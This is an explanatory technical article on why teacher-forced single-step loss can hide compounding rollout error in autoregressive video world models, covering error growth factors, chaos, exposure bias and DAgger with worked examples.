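# Why single-step prediction loss can hide compounding error in autoregressive video world models

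## How a video world model is trained, run and scored

A video world model is a neural network that predicts the next frames of a video from the frames before them and, usually, from actions such as a player's key presses or a robot's motor commands. The broader term "world model" has no settled meaning. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) found researchers in several fields using it for quite different systems. A video world model is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a sequence piece by piece and bases each new piece on those it has already produced. A rollout is a run in which the model continues from its own predictions. The rollout's horizon is its number of steps.

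People want these models for their rollouts. In an interactive game, the model replaces the game engine, as GameNGen does for the shooter DOOM, and has to keep producing frames for as long as someone plays. A robot planner uses the model to try out actions before the robot moves. The planner in *CARE-WM* (Lin and Zhao, 2026) compares 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds and rolls the model forward five steps for every candidate. Engineers also run trained agents inside a world model to search for situations where the agents fail. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a model for that purpose. It too can continue only from its own predictions, because a new test has no recorded episode to follow.

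Developers usually train a world model to predict a single step from real frames, and they often score it on the same task. A model can do very well on that task and still produce a video that becomes incoherent when it runs for longer.

### One frame through a working system

*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, which simulates the car-football game Rocket League for four players at once. MIRA's design is typical enough to serve as the example here.

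An encoder first compresses the video into latents, the numerical form in which the model makes its predictions. MIRA's encoder takes a block of 32 by 32 pixels over two consecutive frames, which holds 6,144 numbers at three colour values per pixel, and replaces it with 32 numbers. Each latent covers two frames, so video at 20 frames per second becomes 10 latents per second. Prediction then takes much less computation, and the model doesn't have to predict fine texture that has little to do with how the scene moves. When Hu and colleagues trained comparable models directly on pixels, the generated frames were roughly eight to ten times as far from real play on a standard measure of image statistics.

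The model then predicts from a history of past frames. MIRA keeps a window of the 20 most recent latents, which covers two seconds of play. At the start of a session, the system fills this window from a clip of real gameplay. The prediction network takes the window and the players' key presses, starts the next latent as random noise, and removes the noise in a few steps. A decoder turns the finished latent into two video frames for each player. The system then adds the new latent to the window, drops the oldest one, and repeats the cycle. Each cycle takes about 70 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

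After 20 cycles, or two seconds of play, no real latents remain in the window and the model works entirely from its own output. Hu and colleagues measured up to five minutes of play, which takes 3,000 cycles.

There is nothing suspect about building a video one step at a time. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Frames the Future*, a survey of the field, start from the ordinary chain rule of probability:

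p(y₁, y₂, y₃, …) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

Here each y is a frame or a group of frames, and actions enter as further conditions. The equation is exact, so a model that got every one-step probability right, given the whole history, would also get the probability of the whole video right. Real systems keep only a bounded window of history, and their one-step predictions contain errors.

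### Teacher forcing

During training, the real video is available, so the model does not have to run on its own output. Under teacher forcing, the model makes every prediction from real frames, regardless of what it predicted before. This is like a teacher giving students the correct answer to part one of an exam before they start part two, which builds on it. Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced the term in 1989, when the practice was already common.

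Teacher forcing is popular mainly because it is fast. A rollout has to generate frames in order, since frame 50 cannot begin until frame 49 exists. With teacher forcing, the history for every prediction exists in advance. Chen and colleagues explain that a transformer can therefore process a complete training sequence in parallel, with a mask that blocks each prediction from using later frames.

Models that generate by removing noise need two versions of each frame during training, a noised one to restore and a clean one to serve as history for later frames. *Causal Self Forcing* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to join a clean copy of the clip to a noised copy. This doubles the sequence length, and a mask lets each noised frame draw only on the clean frames before it. In *Causal-rCM*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) compute the loss only on the noised half and call teacher forcing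 "stable and parallelizable".

The stability comes from the gradients, which determine how far training adjusts each weight in the network. When a model trains on a rollout, the gradient passes back through every step and is multiplied by a factor at each one. Over fifty steps, a factor of 1.2 enlarges the gradient about 9,100 times, while a factor of 0.8 shrinks it to almost nothing. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients inevitably explode for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. It proposes putting the real state back in at intervals, which shortens the chain of multiplications. Full teacher forcing does this at every step. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modelling, treats the interval as a compromise: correcting less often makes training more like actual use, but correcting more often keeps the gradients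 within bounds. Neither paper covers video, but the same multiplication occurs in any model that takes its own output as input.

### One-step error and rollout error

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, define the two errors compactly. Let zₜ be the real latent at time t and f the model, leaving out actions and longer histories to keep the notation short. The one-step error is

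R₁(f) = E ‖f(zₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

and the rollout error at horizon k is

Rₖ(f) = E ‖f(f(… f(zₜ) …)) − zₜ₊ₖ‖², with f applied k times.

E stands for the average over the data, and ‖·‖² for the sum of squared differences across the numbers in a latent. Both errors compare the model's output with real latents. They differ in what goes into the model:

| Step | Input under teacher forcing | Input in a rollout | Target in both cases |
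|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₀ | z₀ | z₁ |
| 2 | z₁ | f(z₀) | z₂ |
| 3 | z₂ | f(f(z₀)) | z₃ |

At step 1 the inputs are identical. From step 2 onwards, the rollout's input includes any mistake in f(z₀), which the model may shrink, preserve or enlarge. Compounding error is rollout error that grows because earlier mistakes are fed back as input.

Scoring longer clips does not expose the problem if the model still predicts each frame from real history. For a process whose statistics do not change over time, Wang and colleagues show that the teacher-forced error equals R₁ at every position in the clip, so a prediction of frame 300 is on average no worse than a prediction of frame 2. A plot of teacher-forced error along the clip is therefore flat, regardless of how Rₖ changes with k.

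Some developers train on both teacher-forced error and rollout error. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the two as its loss, with absolute differences instead of squared ones.

### What the scores measure

The commonest score is mean squared error, or MSE: subtract each predicted value from the real one, square the difference, and average. When the values are pixels, researchers often convert MSE into a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, on a decibel scale:

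PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

M is the largest value a pixel can take. PSNR is MSE converted to a logarithmic scale, so it contains no further information. Higher is better, and a tenfold drop in MSE adds 10 decibels. *Nano World Models* (Huang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open-source system and reports an average of 24.36 decibels on video of real robots. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a frame with that score has an MSE of 10 to the power −2.436, or about 0.0037. The square root is 0.06, so the typical pixel error is about 6% of the range from black to white, or 15 levels out of 255. On a simple simulated maze, the same system averages 36.74 decibels, an error of less than four levels.

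Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing both through a pretrained image-recognition network and measuring the distance between the resulting internal features. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how far the feature statistics of a collection of short generated clips are from those of a collection of real clips, and it does not require a matching recording. Lower is better for both. Hu and colleagues use PSNR and LPIPS only to check how well their encoder and decoder reproduce a given video. They do not apply either metric to rollouts because, they argue, a game has many plausible futures and a rollout can differ from the recording without being wrong.

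None of these scores specifies a prediction horizon. PSNR can be computed on the next frame after a real history or on the five-hundredth frame of a rollout, and the two values may be very different. In Huang and colleagues' standard test, the model receives one real frame and generates three, so the 24.36 decibels reported above covers horizons of one to three steps.

### The diffusion loss

Most current video world models are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models, and their training loss does not look like a next-frame error. It is one all the same. Take the real next latent x and a sample of random noise ε, and mix them:

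x_τ = τx + (1 − τ)ε

With τ at 0.25, the mixture is a quarter frame and three quarters noise. The network v takes the mixture, τ, the history and the actions, and predicts the direction from noise to frame, which is x − ε. In MIRA the loss is

E ‖v(x_τ, τ, history, actions) − (x − ε)‖²

To generate a frame, the system starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Zheng and colleagues note that a network could equally well predict the noise or the clean frame, since the best predictor of one converts into the best predictor of the others. Adding (1 − τ) times the true direction to the mixture gives the clean frame x, so an error in the predicted direction is an error in the predicted frame, rescaled by 1 − τ. The diffusion loss is therefore a squared error on the next frame, with a weight that depends on the noise level.

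Such a system has an inner loop, which removes noise from one frame and may take many steps, and an outer loop, which moves from frame to frame. Only the outer loop's steps count towards the horizon. The teacher-forced loss that *Looking Ahead* (2026) gives for video adds noise to the target but uses clean real frames as the history. It is a one-step loss because no generated frame enters the input. MIRA itself uses a variant called diffusion forcing, which adds a different amount of noise to each frame, including those in the history. Its loss is also one-step, because the frames under the noise are still recorded ones.

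A diffusion model's training loss is also a less direct measure than R₁, because it averages over noise levels and does not measure the distance between a finished frame and the real one.

### A good curve and a bad rollout

A validation curve, which plots the loss on held-out data during training, can therefore be low and flat while rollouts fail, or even improve while they get worse. Lin and Zhao recorded a case in a latent model that learns from images of PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block. Between epochs 10 and 50 of one training run, the teacher-forced validation loss fell by 34.5%, while the mean error at the fifth step of a rollout rose by 80.8%. When the model was given real history instead of its own outputs, its fifth-step prediction improved over the same period, and at epoch 50 the error was 93.3% lower than in the rollout.

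A few rollouts caused the rise in the mean. The fifth-step error fell in 21 of the 32 windows, and three windows account for two thirds of the final total. This was also a single run of a variant that already trained partly on its own predictions, so it shows that the two curves can diverge but not how often they do.

Lin and Zhao also compared finished models on this task. On real histories, a baseline and a version trained partly on its own outputs had almost the same error, at 1.35 and 1.32 thousandths. After each model had fed back five of its own predictions, the errors were 37.3 and 25.1 thousandths.

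*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using a model that predicts a walking robot's physical state rather than video. One step ahead, teacher forcing was slightly more accurate than rollout training, in which the model trains on histories it has generated itself, but it won in only six of ten episodes. At 368 steps, the teacher-forced model's error was 5.9 times as large, and rollout training won in all ten episodes. Even with longer training, to 10,000 iterations, the teacher-forced model was 1.66 times worse than a rule that repeats the last known state.

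Drift, the visible loss of quality or consistency as a rollout lengthens, is common but not inevitable. Hu and colleagues found that MIRA's image statistics held steady for the full five minutes, and they saw some sessions run for hours without collapse. In the October 2026 tests in *WorldProbe* (2026), recent models lasted longer than older ones but still degraded, and the geometry and objects in a scene deteriorated more than the picture's appearance.

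Researchers have four competing explanations for the gap between one-step error and rollout error. The best known is exposure bias, which *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) gives as the cause of breakdowns in robot video. The model trains only on real histories, so its own flawed frames are unlike its training data. The second explanation is that squared error penalises a mistake by its current size, regardless of whether later steps will multiply it. The third is uncertainty and hidden state. When the available frames do not determine what happens next, even a perfect one-step fit leaves an error that accumulates. Other researchers consider one-step training sound and attribute drift to other parts of the system, such as the procedure that samples each frame.

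## How two models with the same one-step error can end far apart

The four explanations give different causes for drift, but all are compatible with the same arithmetic for how errors build up. Error in a rollout depends on the one-step error and the error growth factor, which is how much the model multiplies a small error in its input when it produces the next output. A score computed on real frames does not measure the growth factor, so two models can have the same score but drift by very different amounts in a rollout.

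### The error recursion

With z and f as before, let ẑₖ be the latent that the model has reached at step k of a rollout from z₀. The error at the next step splits into two parts:

ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁ = [f(ẑₖ) − f(zₖ)] + [f(zₖ) − zₖ₊₁]

The second bracket is the mistake that the model makes on a real input. Call its largest size e. The first bracket is the change in the model's output when a flawed input replaces the real one. If the model never multiplies the distance between two inputs by more than L, this change is at most L times the current error. Writing Eₖ for the size of the rollout error at step k gives

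Eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·Eₖ + e

The rollout starts from a real latent, so E₀ = 0. The limit on the error is then e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After K steps it is a geometric series:

E_K ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)) = e(L^K − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1 the fraction is undefined, but the series simply adds up to Ke.

*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) applies this recursion to latent world models and distinguishes three cases. If L is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total never exceeds e/(1 − L). If L equals 1, the bound on the total grows linearly with the number of steps. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, and a smaller e only delays the growth. The recursion is the same whatever the source of e, and part of e may remain even after a perfect fit.

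Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) made this constant central to the study of compounding error in models that agents use for planning. They extended an earlier result from deterministic to random predictions and proved that some linear models reach the limit exactly.

### Two models with the same score

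Suppose the state of a very simple world consists of two numbers, x and y, and y is 0 in every recorded state. Two models predict x perfectly. Both predict the next y with the formula

y′ = L·y + 0.01

but L is 0.9 in one model and 1.1 in the other.

On recorded data y is 0, so the first term is 0 and both models output 0.01 where the right answer is 0. Their squared error is 0.0001 on every example, so more test data from the same world would not show a difference between them.

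In a rollout, each model receives its own previous y. After one step both have y = 0.01. The next step gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.019 for one and 1.1 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.021 for the other. The correct value stays at 0, so y is itself the rollout error:

| Step | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0190 | 0.02 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0651 | 0.10 | 0.1594 |
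| 20 | 0.0878 | 0.20 | 0.5727 |
| 50 | 0.0995 | 0.50 | 11.64 |
| 100 | 0.1000 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

By step 50 one model's error is 117 times the other's, and its squared error is nearly 13,700 times as large. The models differ only in how they respond when y is not 0, which never happens in the recorded data.

Training on the same data would not correct L either. The derivative of the squared error with respect to L is 2y(L·y + 0.01), which is 0 whenever y is 0, so gradient descent leaves L at its initial value. A real network uses the same weights to process many inputs, so training also changes its response to inputs outside the data, but only as a side effect. Recorded video likewise covers a tiny part of all possible images. The number y could represent a faint colour cast that no camera in the training set produced.

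Reducing one-step error can have a limited effect on rollout error. If the model with L = 1.1 had a one-step error of 0.001 instead of 0.01, its squared error would be a hundred times lower, but its rollout error would still pass 1 at step 49 instead of step 26. If the model with L = 0.9 had a one-step error of 0.1, its squared error would be a hundred times higher than in the original example, but from step 25 onwards its rollout error would still be lower than that of the original model with L = 1.1.

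When L is above 1, early mistakes also contribute more to the final error than later ones. With L = 1.1, the 0.01 added at the first step grows to 1.07 by step 50, and the first eight steps account for more than half of the final error. With L = 0.9, the first step's contribution has almost disappeared by step 50.

### Real inputs or the model's own inputs

The recursion above combines the error on real inputs with the model's growth factor. Comparing the model with the world at the state the model has reached gives another way to split the same rollout error. The growth factor is then the world's, and e is the one-step error on the model's own states.

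*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) takes this second route, and its proof requires a limit on the one-step error at every state the rollouts visit. Armegioiu (2026), in *Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts*, derives a version for generative models of fluids, which produce a distribution of outcomes instead of a single one. This version also takes the growth from the true dynamics and measures the one-step error on the model's own rollout.

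In the example, suppose the world returns any state to y = 0 in one step, so that its own growth factor is 0. At step 50, the model with L = 1.1 receives y = 10.57 and outputs 11.64. The correct output is 0, so the one-step error at that state is 11.64, not 0.01. The first way of splitting the drift attributes it to a large growth factor, and the second attributes the same drift to a large one-step error away from the data.

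Asadi and colleagues' theorem lets us use the smaller of the two growth factors, the model's or the world's, but it assumes that the model is accurate to within e at every state and for every action. A validation score cannot establish this because it covers only recorded states.

### Errors have a direction

A video latent contains thousands of numbers, and the model may enlarge some errors while shrinking others. The Jacobian describes this in a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. If one step of a model multiplies errors in one direction by 1.1 and errors in another by 0.9, an error of 0.01 grows to 1.17 after 50 steps in the first direction but shrinks to 0.00005 in the second, even though a score that measures only the size of the initial error is the same for both.

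Over a rollout, the Jacobians of successive steps multiply. *WM-Quant* (2026), which studies the damage from storing a latent world model in low-precision numbers, writes the final error as the sum of the errors added at each step, each multiplied by the Jacobians of all later steps. The order of the steps matters because one step may rotate an error into a direction that the next step enlarges.

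Two kinds of error can also amplify each other. Suppose errors in an object's position and appearance would each shrink to 0.9 of their size at every step on their own, but each also adds 0.2 of its size to the other. If they start out equal, both are multiplied by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 at every step and grow without limit. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) proves the general result for models that predict a network's nodes and the connections between them: whenever each kind of error affects the other, the joint growth factor is higher than either kind would have alone.

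An error can even grow for a while in a system where all errors eventually die out. Take two errors a and b that follow

a′ = 0.9a + b and b′ = 0.9b

and start with a = 0 and b = 0.01. By step 10, a has reached 0.039. It then declines, but the combined error doesn't fall below its starting size until step 35. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, argue that this temporary growth is a major cause of failure in learned physics simulators, because people use them over tens or hundreds of steps and the eventual decay comes too late. They also write that it can happen when each step is contractive. That is true if "contractive" refers to the long-run factors, or eigenvalues, which are 0.9 here. If every step shrank every possible error, no sequence of steps could enlarge one.

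Pervez and Locatello tested this by adding a training penalty on Jacobians that produce temporary error growth. On a simulated two-dimensional fluid, networks trained with and without the penalty had almost the same one-step error, but within 20 steps the plain network's error was five times as large as the penalised network's. On an equation for shallow-water waves, one plain network's one-step error was about a quarter of its penalised counterpart's, yet its rollout became unstable at around step 100, while the penalised network's stayed bounded for all 2,000 steps of the test. The wave equation is not chaotic, so the instability came from the network. These experiments did not involve video, and the penalty may have changed more than error growth, but the trained networks behaved much like the two models in the example.

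### Growth that comes from the world

The fluid in the first of those tests is chaotic, and a chaotic world enlarges small differences by itself. Two almost identical states separate, on average, by a factor of exp(λt) over a time t, where λ is the leading Lyapunov exponent of the system. A model that reproduces this behaviour must separate them too. Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026), in *Small Models, Strong Priors*, a paper on learned physics solvers, state the resulting floor:

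L ≥ exp(λΔt)

Here Δt is the time that one step covers. The floor applies only to models that get the dynamics right. A model that always outputs the same frame has L = 0, but it is useless.

The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection in the atmosphere, has a leading Lyapunov exponent of about 0.9. With steps of 0.01 time units, the floor on error growth per step is exp(0.009), or about 1.009. Over 1,000 steps, that multiplies an error by about 8,100. Shorter steps don't reduce this total, because halving Δt brings the floor per step closer to 1 but doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same time.

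The dynamics of the world being modeled account for more of a rollout's error in some cases than in others. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained one-step networks on simulated linear systems whose stability they could set. Rollout error soon settled at a constant level in stable systems, but grew too fast to plot in unstable ones. They concluded that the system's dynamics affect rollout error more than any choice about data or training.

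That conclusion comes from comparing different systems, but models of the same system can also differ widely. Sankaran and colleagues compared their 9.5-million-parameter solver with the 1.2-billion-parameter Walrus on a fluid heated from below. Their one-step errors were close, at 0.0065 for the solver and 0.0059 for Walrus. Over the first 20 steps of a rollout, the solver's average error was 1.44 and Walrus's was 0.099. The same floor applied to both models, so chaos alone cannot explain why one error was more than 14 times the other. Over steps 21 to 60, the solver's error was 1.17 and Walrus's was 0.64, so Walrus's advantage shrank as its own rollouts deteriorated.

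A model can come close to the leading exponent and still get another exponent wrong. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained one set of networks on the Lorenz system using squared error alone, and another set to match the system's Jacobian as well. The two sets had comparable errors on the usual test. The networks trained on squared error alone came close to the leading exponent of 0.9 but got wrong the exponent whose true value is about −14.5. This exponent describes how quickly the system pulls a disturbed state back towards the states it normally visits, which is the role y has in the worked example. With the simplest type of network, a measure of the distance between the generated and true long-run distributions was 19.0 after training on squared error alone and 0.68 after training on the Jacobian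 too.

The squared-error networks still failed when Park and colleagues added training states from outside the normal range, so missing data does not fully explain the failure. Their remedy used the true Jacobian, which they could compute because they knew the Lorenz equations. It has no direct equivalent for video, because recorded frames don't come with the equations needed to compute a Jacobian.

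### A trade between accuracy and stability

Developers may be able to lower L by accepting a higher e. Sankaran and colleagues reported that rollout training had this effect on their solvers. For sound waves scattering in a maze, it raised the one-step error from 0.0016 to 0.0017 and reduced the error over steps 21 to 60 from 0.041 to 0.027. For a shearing fluid, the one-step error rose from 0.0015 to 0.0023, and the later error fell from 0.38 to 0.25. For the heated fluid, both errors rose. Their explanation is that training can move a model along the trade-off but cannot take L below the floor. The figures fit that explanation, but they are prediction errors, not measurements of L.

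Lowering L too far can make a model worse, even without chaos. Asadi and colleagues limited the size of the weights in networks that modelled two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They then trained agents inside each model and tested them on the real task. The agents trained in models with an intermediate limit did best. A very tight limit prevents a network from representing real changes in the world, because its predictions can't vary enough with the state.

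### Why the bounds exaggerate drift

The formula e(L^K − 1)/(L − 1) gives the worst-case error, and the error in a real rollout can be far smaller. The derivation adds the sizes of successive errors as if they all pointed the same way, but errors in unrelated directions partly cancel. With L = 1 and a one-step error of 0.01, the worst-case error after 50 steps is 0.5. If each new error points in a random direction, the typical total is about 0.07.

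L is also the largest factor by which a step can multiply an error, across all inputs and error directions, and the formula applies it at every step. Real errors may rarely grow by that much. They also can't grow exponentially forever, because pixel values have a fixed range and many networks have bounded outputs. In Pervez and Locatello's fluid test, the plain network's error stopped growing after about 60 steps, when its prediction was unrelated to the true flow.

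Models that predict tokens, which are entries from a fixed list, have another form of protection. *WM-Quant* points out that choosing a token removes small numerical errors before the next step, whereas a model that feeds back continuous latents carries them forward. Wrong tokens still add up, however. *ROTE* (Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari, 2026), a benchmark on sequences of symbols, calculates the chance of getting a whole sequence right by multiplying the chances of being right at each step. With a 1% chance of error at every step, a model has a 61% chance of getting 50 symbols in a row right.

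Song and Cai's results show how much these estimates can exaggerate error growth. For networks in which every node connects to every other, they estimated a growth factor of 224.9 per step, which would multiply an error by roughly 10 to the power 75 over 32 steps. The measured error did not grow between steps 4 and 32, and none of the three runs diverged. On a different type of network, the estimate was only 24.3, but all three runs diverged. Song and Cai do report that higher estimates tend to go with faster growth, but the estimates are too loose to reliably predict how fast error will grow in any single model.

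The theory for video has the same weakness. *MotionCore* (2026) derives a limit on rollout error for a video simulator and notes that the limit is informative only if the latent dynamics do not noticeably enlarge errors. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), on video models for robots, assumes an error growth factor below 1. Under that assumption, rollout error stays bounded however long the video runs. The analysis therefore cannot show whether a given model will drift, which depends on how the trained model responds to its own imperfect frames.

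## The view that the model fails because it never trains on its own frames

A model's response to imperfect frames depends partly on its training, and teacher forcing gives it only real frames as input. According to the exposure-bias explanation, the model is therefore likely to make a larger error after a flawed frame than after a real one, and that error makes the subsequent history even less like the training data.

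The mathematical case for this view comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert.

### How a small error rate can cost T²e

Suppose a program learns to drive by predicting an expert's steering from the view of the road. The expert rarely drifts towards the edge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that in this setting the upper bound on how much worse the program does than the expert over the whole drive grows with the square of the drive's length.

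Let the task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each. Let eₜ be the probability that the program's choice at step t differs from the expert's, in the situations the expert would reach at that step. The average of eₜ over the T steps is e, the error rate that a test on held-out recordings measures.

Until its first mistake, the program is in exactly the situations that the expert would be in. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ. After that, the program may be somewhere that the recordings never went, and its error rate on recordings puts no limit on what it does. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every remaining step, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over every possible time for the first mistake gives

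extra cost ≤ Σ eₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ eₜ = T²e

If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the total would be Te. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, Te is 0.1 and T²e is 10. When eₜ is the same at every step, the sum in the middle is about half of T²e, or 5.05 here.

Some tasks come close to this limit. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes, describes a game in which a player presses button 0 or button 1 in each round after seeing a picture of a 0 or a 1. In the first round, the right button is the one in the picture. After that, the right button is the same as in the previous round if the picture shows 0, and the other one if it shows 1. Suppose a program follows this rule, starting each time from its own previous answer, but makes a random slip once in a thousand rounds. After one slip, every answer is wrong until another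 slip happens to put it right. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e)

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes this formula from earlier work by Kääriäinen. For 100 rounds, it gives an expected 4.7 mistakes. If someone corrected the program's previous answer before each round, as happens in teacher forcing, the expected number would be 0.1.

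### How training on the program's own states can restore Te

Ross and colleagues also proved that the cost can grow in proportion to T if the program's error rate is low in the states it reaches by itself. A state is the situation in which the program has to choose.

Imagine that the program drives for t steps and then hands the wheel to the expert. Moving the handover one step later changes a single choice, which the program now makes in a state that it has reached by itself. With an average probability of e, that choice differs from the expert's, and the difference adds at most some amount u to the cost of the rest of the drive. Moving the handover from the start of the drive to the end takes T such changes, so

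extra cost ≤ uTe

The e in this formula is the error rate in the program's own states, which a test on expert recordings does not measure. The bound also depends on u, which is a small constant if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. In that case the bound grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is T²e again. T²e is a worst case, and later results weaken the dependence on T under further assumptions.

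In the button game, u is 1, because an expert who has followed all the pictures gives the right answer in the next round regardless of what the program did in this one. But the program's average error rate in its own states is 4.7% rather than 0.1%, and 100 × 0.047 is again 4.7 mistakes. Further training could not lower that rate, because the program cannot detect an earlier slip from the current picture and the previous answer alone, and would have to remember the earlier pictures.

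Where the state does reveal the mistake, training can help. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which first trains a program on the expert's recordings. It then runs that program, asks the expert for the right action in every state the program reached, adds these examples to the data, and retrains on the whole collection. Each repetition adds states that the program's own mistakes lead to. They proved that if the loss is strongly convex, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the trained programs has an error rate in its own states close to the best that any single program could achieve on all the data collected. Neural networks do not generally meet the convexity condition.

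One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program stopped falling off. In Super Mario Bros., the program trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further back, so the recordings did not show how to get free. Programs trained with DAgger reached those positions during training, were shown what the expert would do there, and learned to escape.

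Their third test is closer to video because the program's input includes its own earlier predictions. The program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the image of the current letter and its guess at the previous one. Without the previous letter, it got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter (teacher forcing) raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small, but only a small part of the input came from earlier guesses, whereas in a long video rollout the entire history comes from earlier predictions.

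### From actions to words and frames

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) brought the term "exposure bias" into text generation and argued that the mismatch between training and use makes a language model's errors accumulate quickly. Its remedy, MIXER, starts with a model trained by teacher forcing and gradually shifts it to training on its own predictions. MIXER also replaces the word-by-word loss with a score for the whole output, such as its overlap with a human translation. It beat teacher forcing on summarisation, translation and image captioning. Because MIXER changed both the loss and the histories the model trained on, these results do not show how much of the gain came from removing exposure bias.

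Teacher forcing is equivalent to imitation learning from an expert's recordings if one chooses the right loss. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows this for text by treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. For a video world model, the state is the history together with the player's or robot's latest action, the model's choice is the next frame, and the expert is the real world.

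The analogy is looser for video than for text. A program either matches the expert's choice or doesn't, but a predicted frame is always at least slightly wrong. Someone therefore has to decide how large an error counts as a mistake. The imitation bound also caps the loss at each step at 1, so it grows with the square of T. The error in the previous section's recursion has no such cap and can grow exponentially.

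A more practical difference is that DAgger needs an expert who can be consulted in any state. A recording shows what followed a real frame, but not what should follow a smeared frame the model has just generated. *Sparse Forcing* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason exposure bias is hard to reduce in video diffusion models. Scheduled sampling and Self Forcing both train on generated histories, so each needs a substitute for the missing correct next frame. *Sparse Forcing* also notes that diffusion forcing leaves the mismatch between training and inference in place.

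Papers on diffusion models also use "exposure bias" for a different problem, which can occur even in a single still image. The model trains on real images with noise added, but during generation each denoising step starts from the result of the previous one. *SOAR* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense. Its method takes one denoising step with the current model, then trains the model to get from there back to the clean image. It scored 0.78 on a test of whether images match their descriptions, compared with 0.70 for ordinary fine-tuning. This mismatch occurs between denoising steps (the inner loop), whereas drift builds up from frame to frame (the outer loop), so fixing one may not fix the other.

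### Do sequence models recover from their mistakes?

Some language-modelling researchers doubt that exposure bias does much harm. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues on theoretical grounds that teacher forcing follows directly from the chain rule and from maximising the probability of the training data. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution exactly under this procedure, and its own text would then have the same statistics as real text. Schmidt therefore regards exposure bias as a failure to generalise and recommends better regularisation. This view is compatible with the imitation bounds, where the extra cost is zero if e is zero, but it attributes the fault to what the model failed to learn from real histories, not to the use of real histories in training.

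Experiments on language models also provide evidence against this view. If errors in the history do serious harm, replacing the model's own history with a real one should make its next output much better. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave it passages of 20 to 60 words, either real or written by the model, and scored the next 20 words. Real passages improved the automatic scores by about 1% at most, and the improvement did not grow with the length of the passage. Human raters also scored the quality of the text from 0 to 5, and the difference between the two conditions was 0.02 to 0.04 points.

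Shuffling the words of the real passage lowered one standard score by 6% to 10%, so the test could detect damage. When the model continued from a shuffled passage, however, the drop in score shrank as the text got further from the damage. He et al. call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias. They also acknowledge that a model that ignored its history altogether would easily pass their test.

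Arora and colleagues replied with a measurement based on the imitation bounds. They had a small version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens, and compared its probabilities for each next token with those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the expert. The total error exceeded Te, the amount expected if errors did not accumulate, by 61% when the model always chose the most probable token, by 39% with ordinary random sampling, and by 25% when sampling was made more random. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length.

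They also tested whether perplexity, the usual teacher-forced score for language models, reflects this accumulation. Across text lengths, its correlation with the average one-step error was 0.9997, as expected, since one is calculated from the other. Its correlation with the error per step on the model's own text was only 0.40. They tested only one model, so the result does not show how often perplexity would rank two models wrongly.

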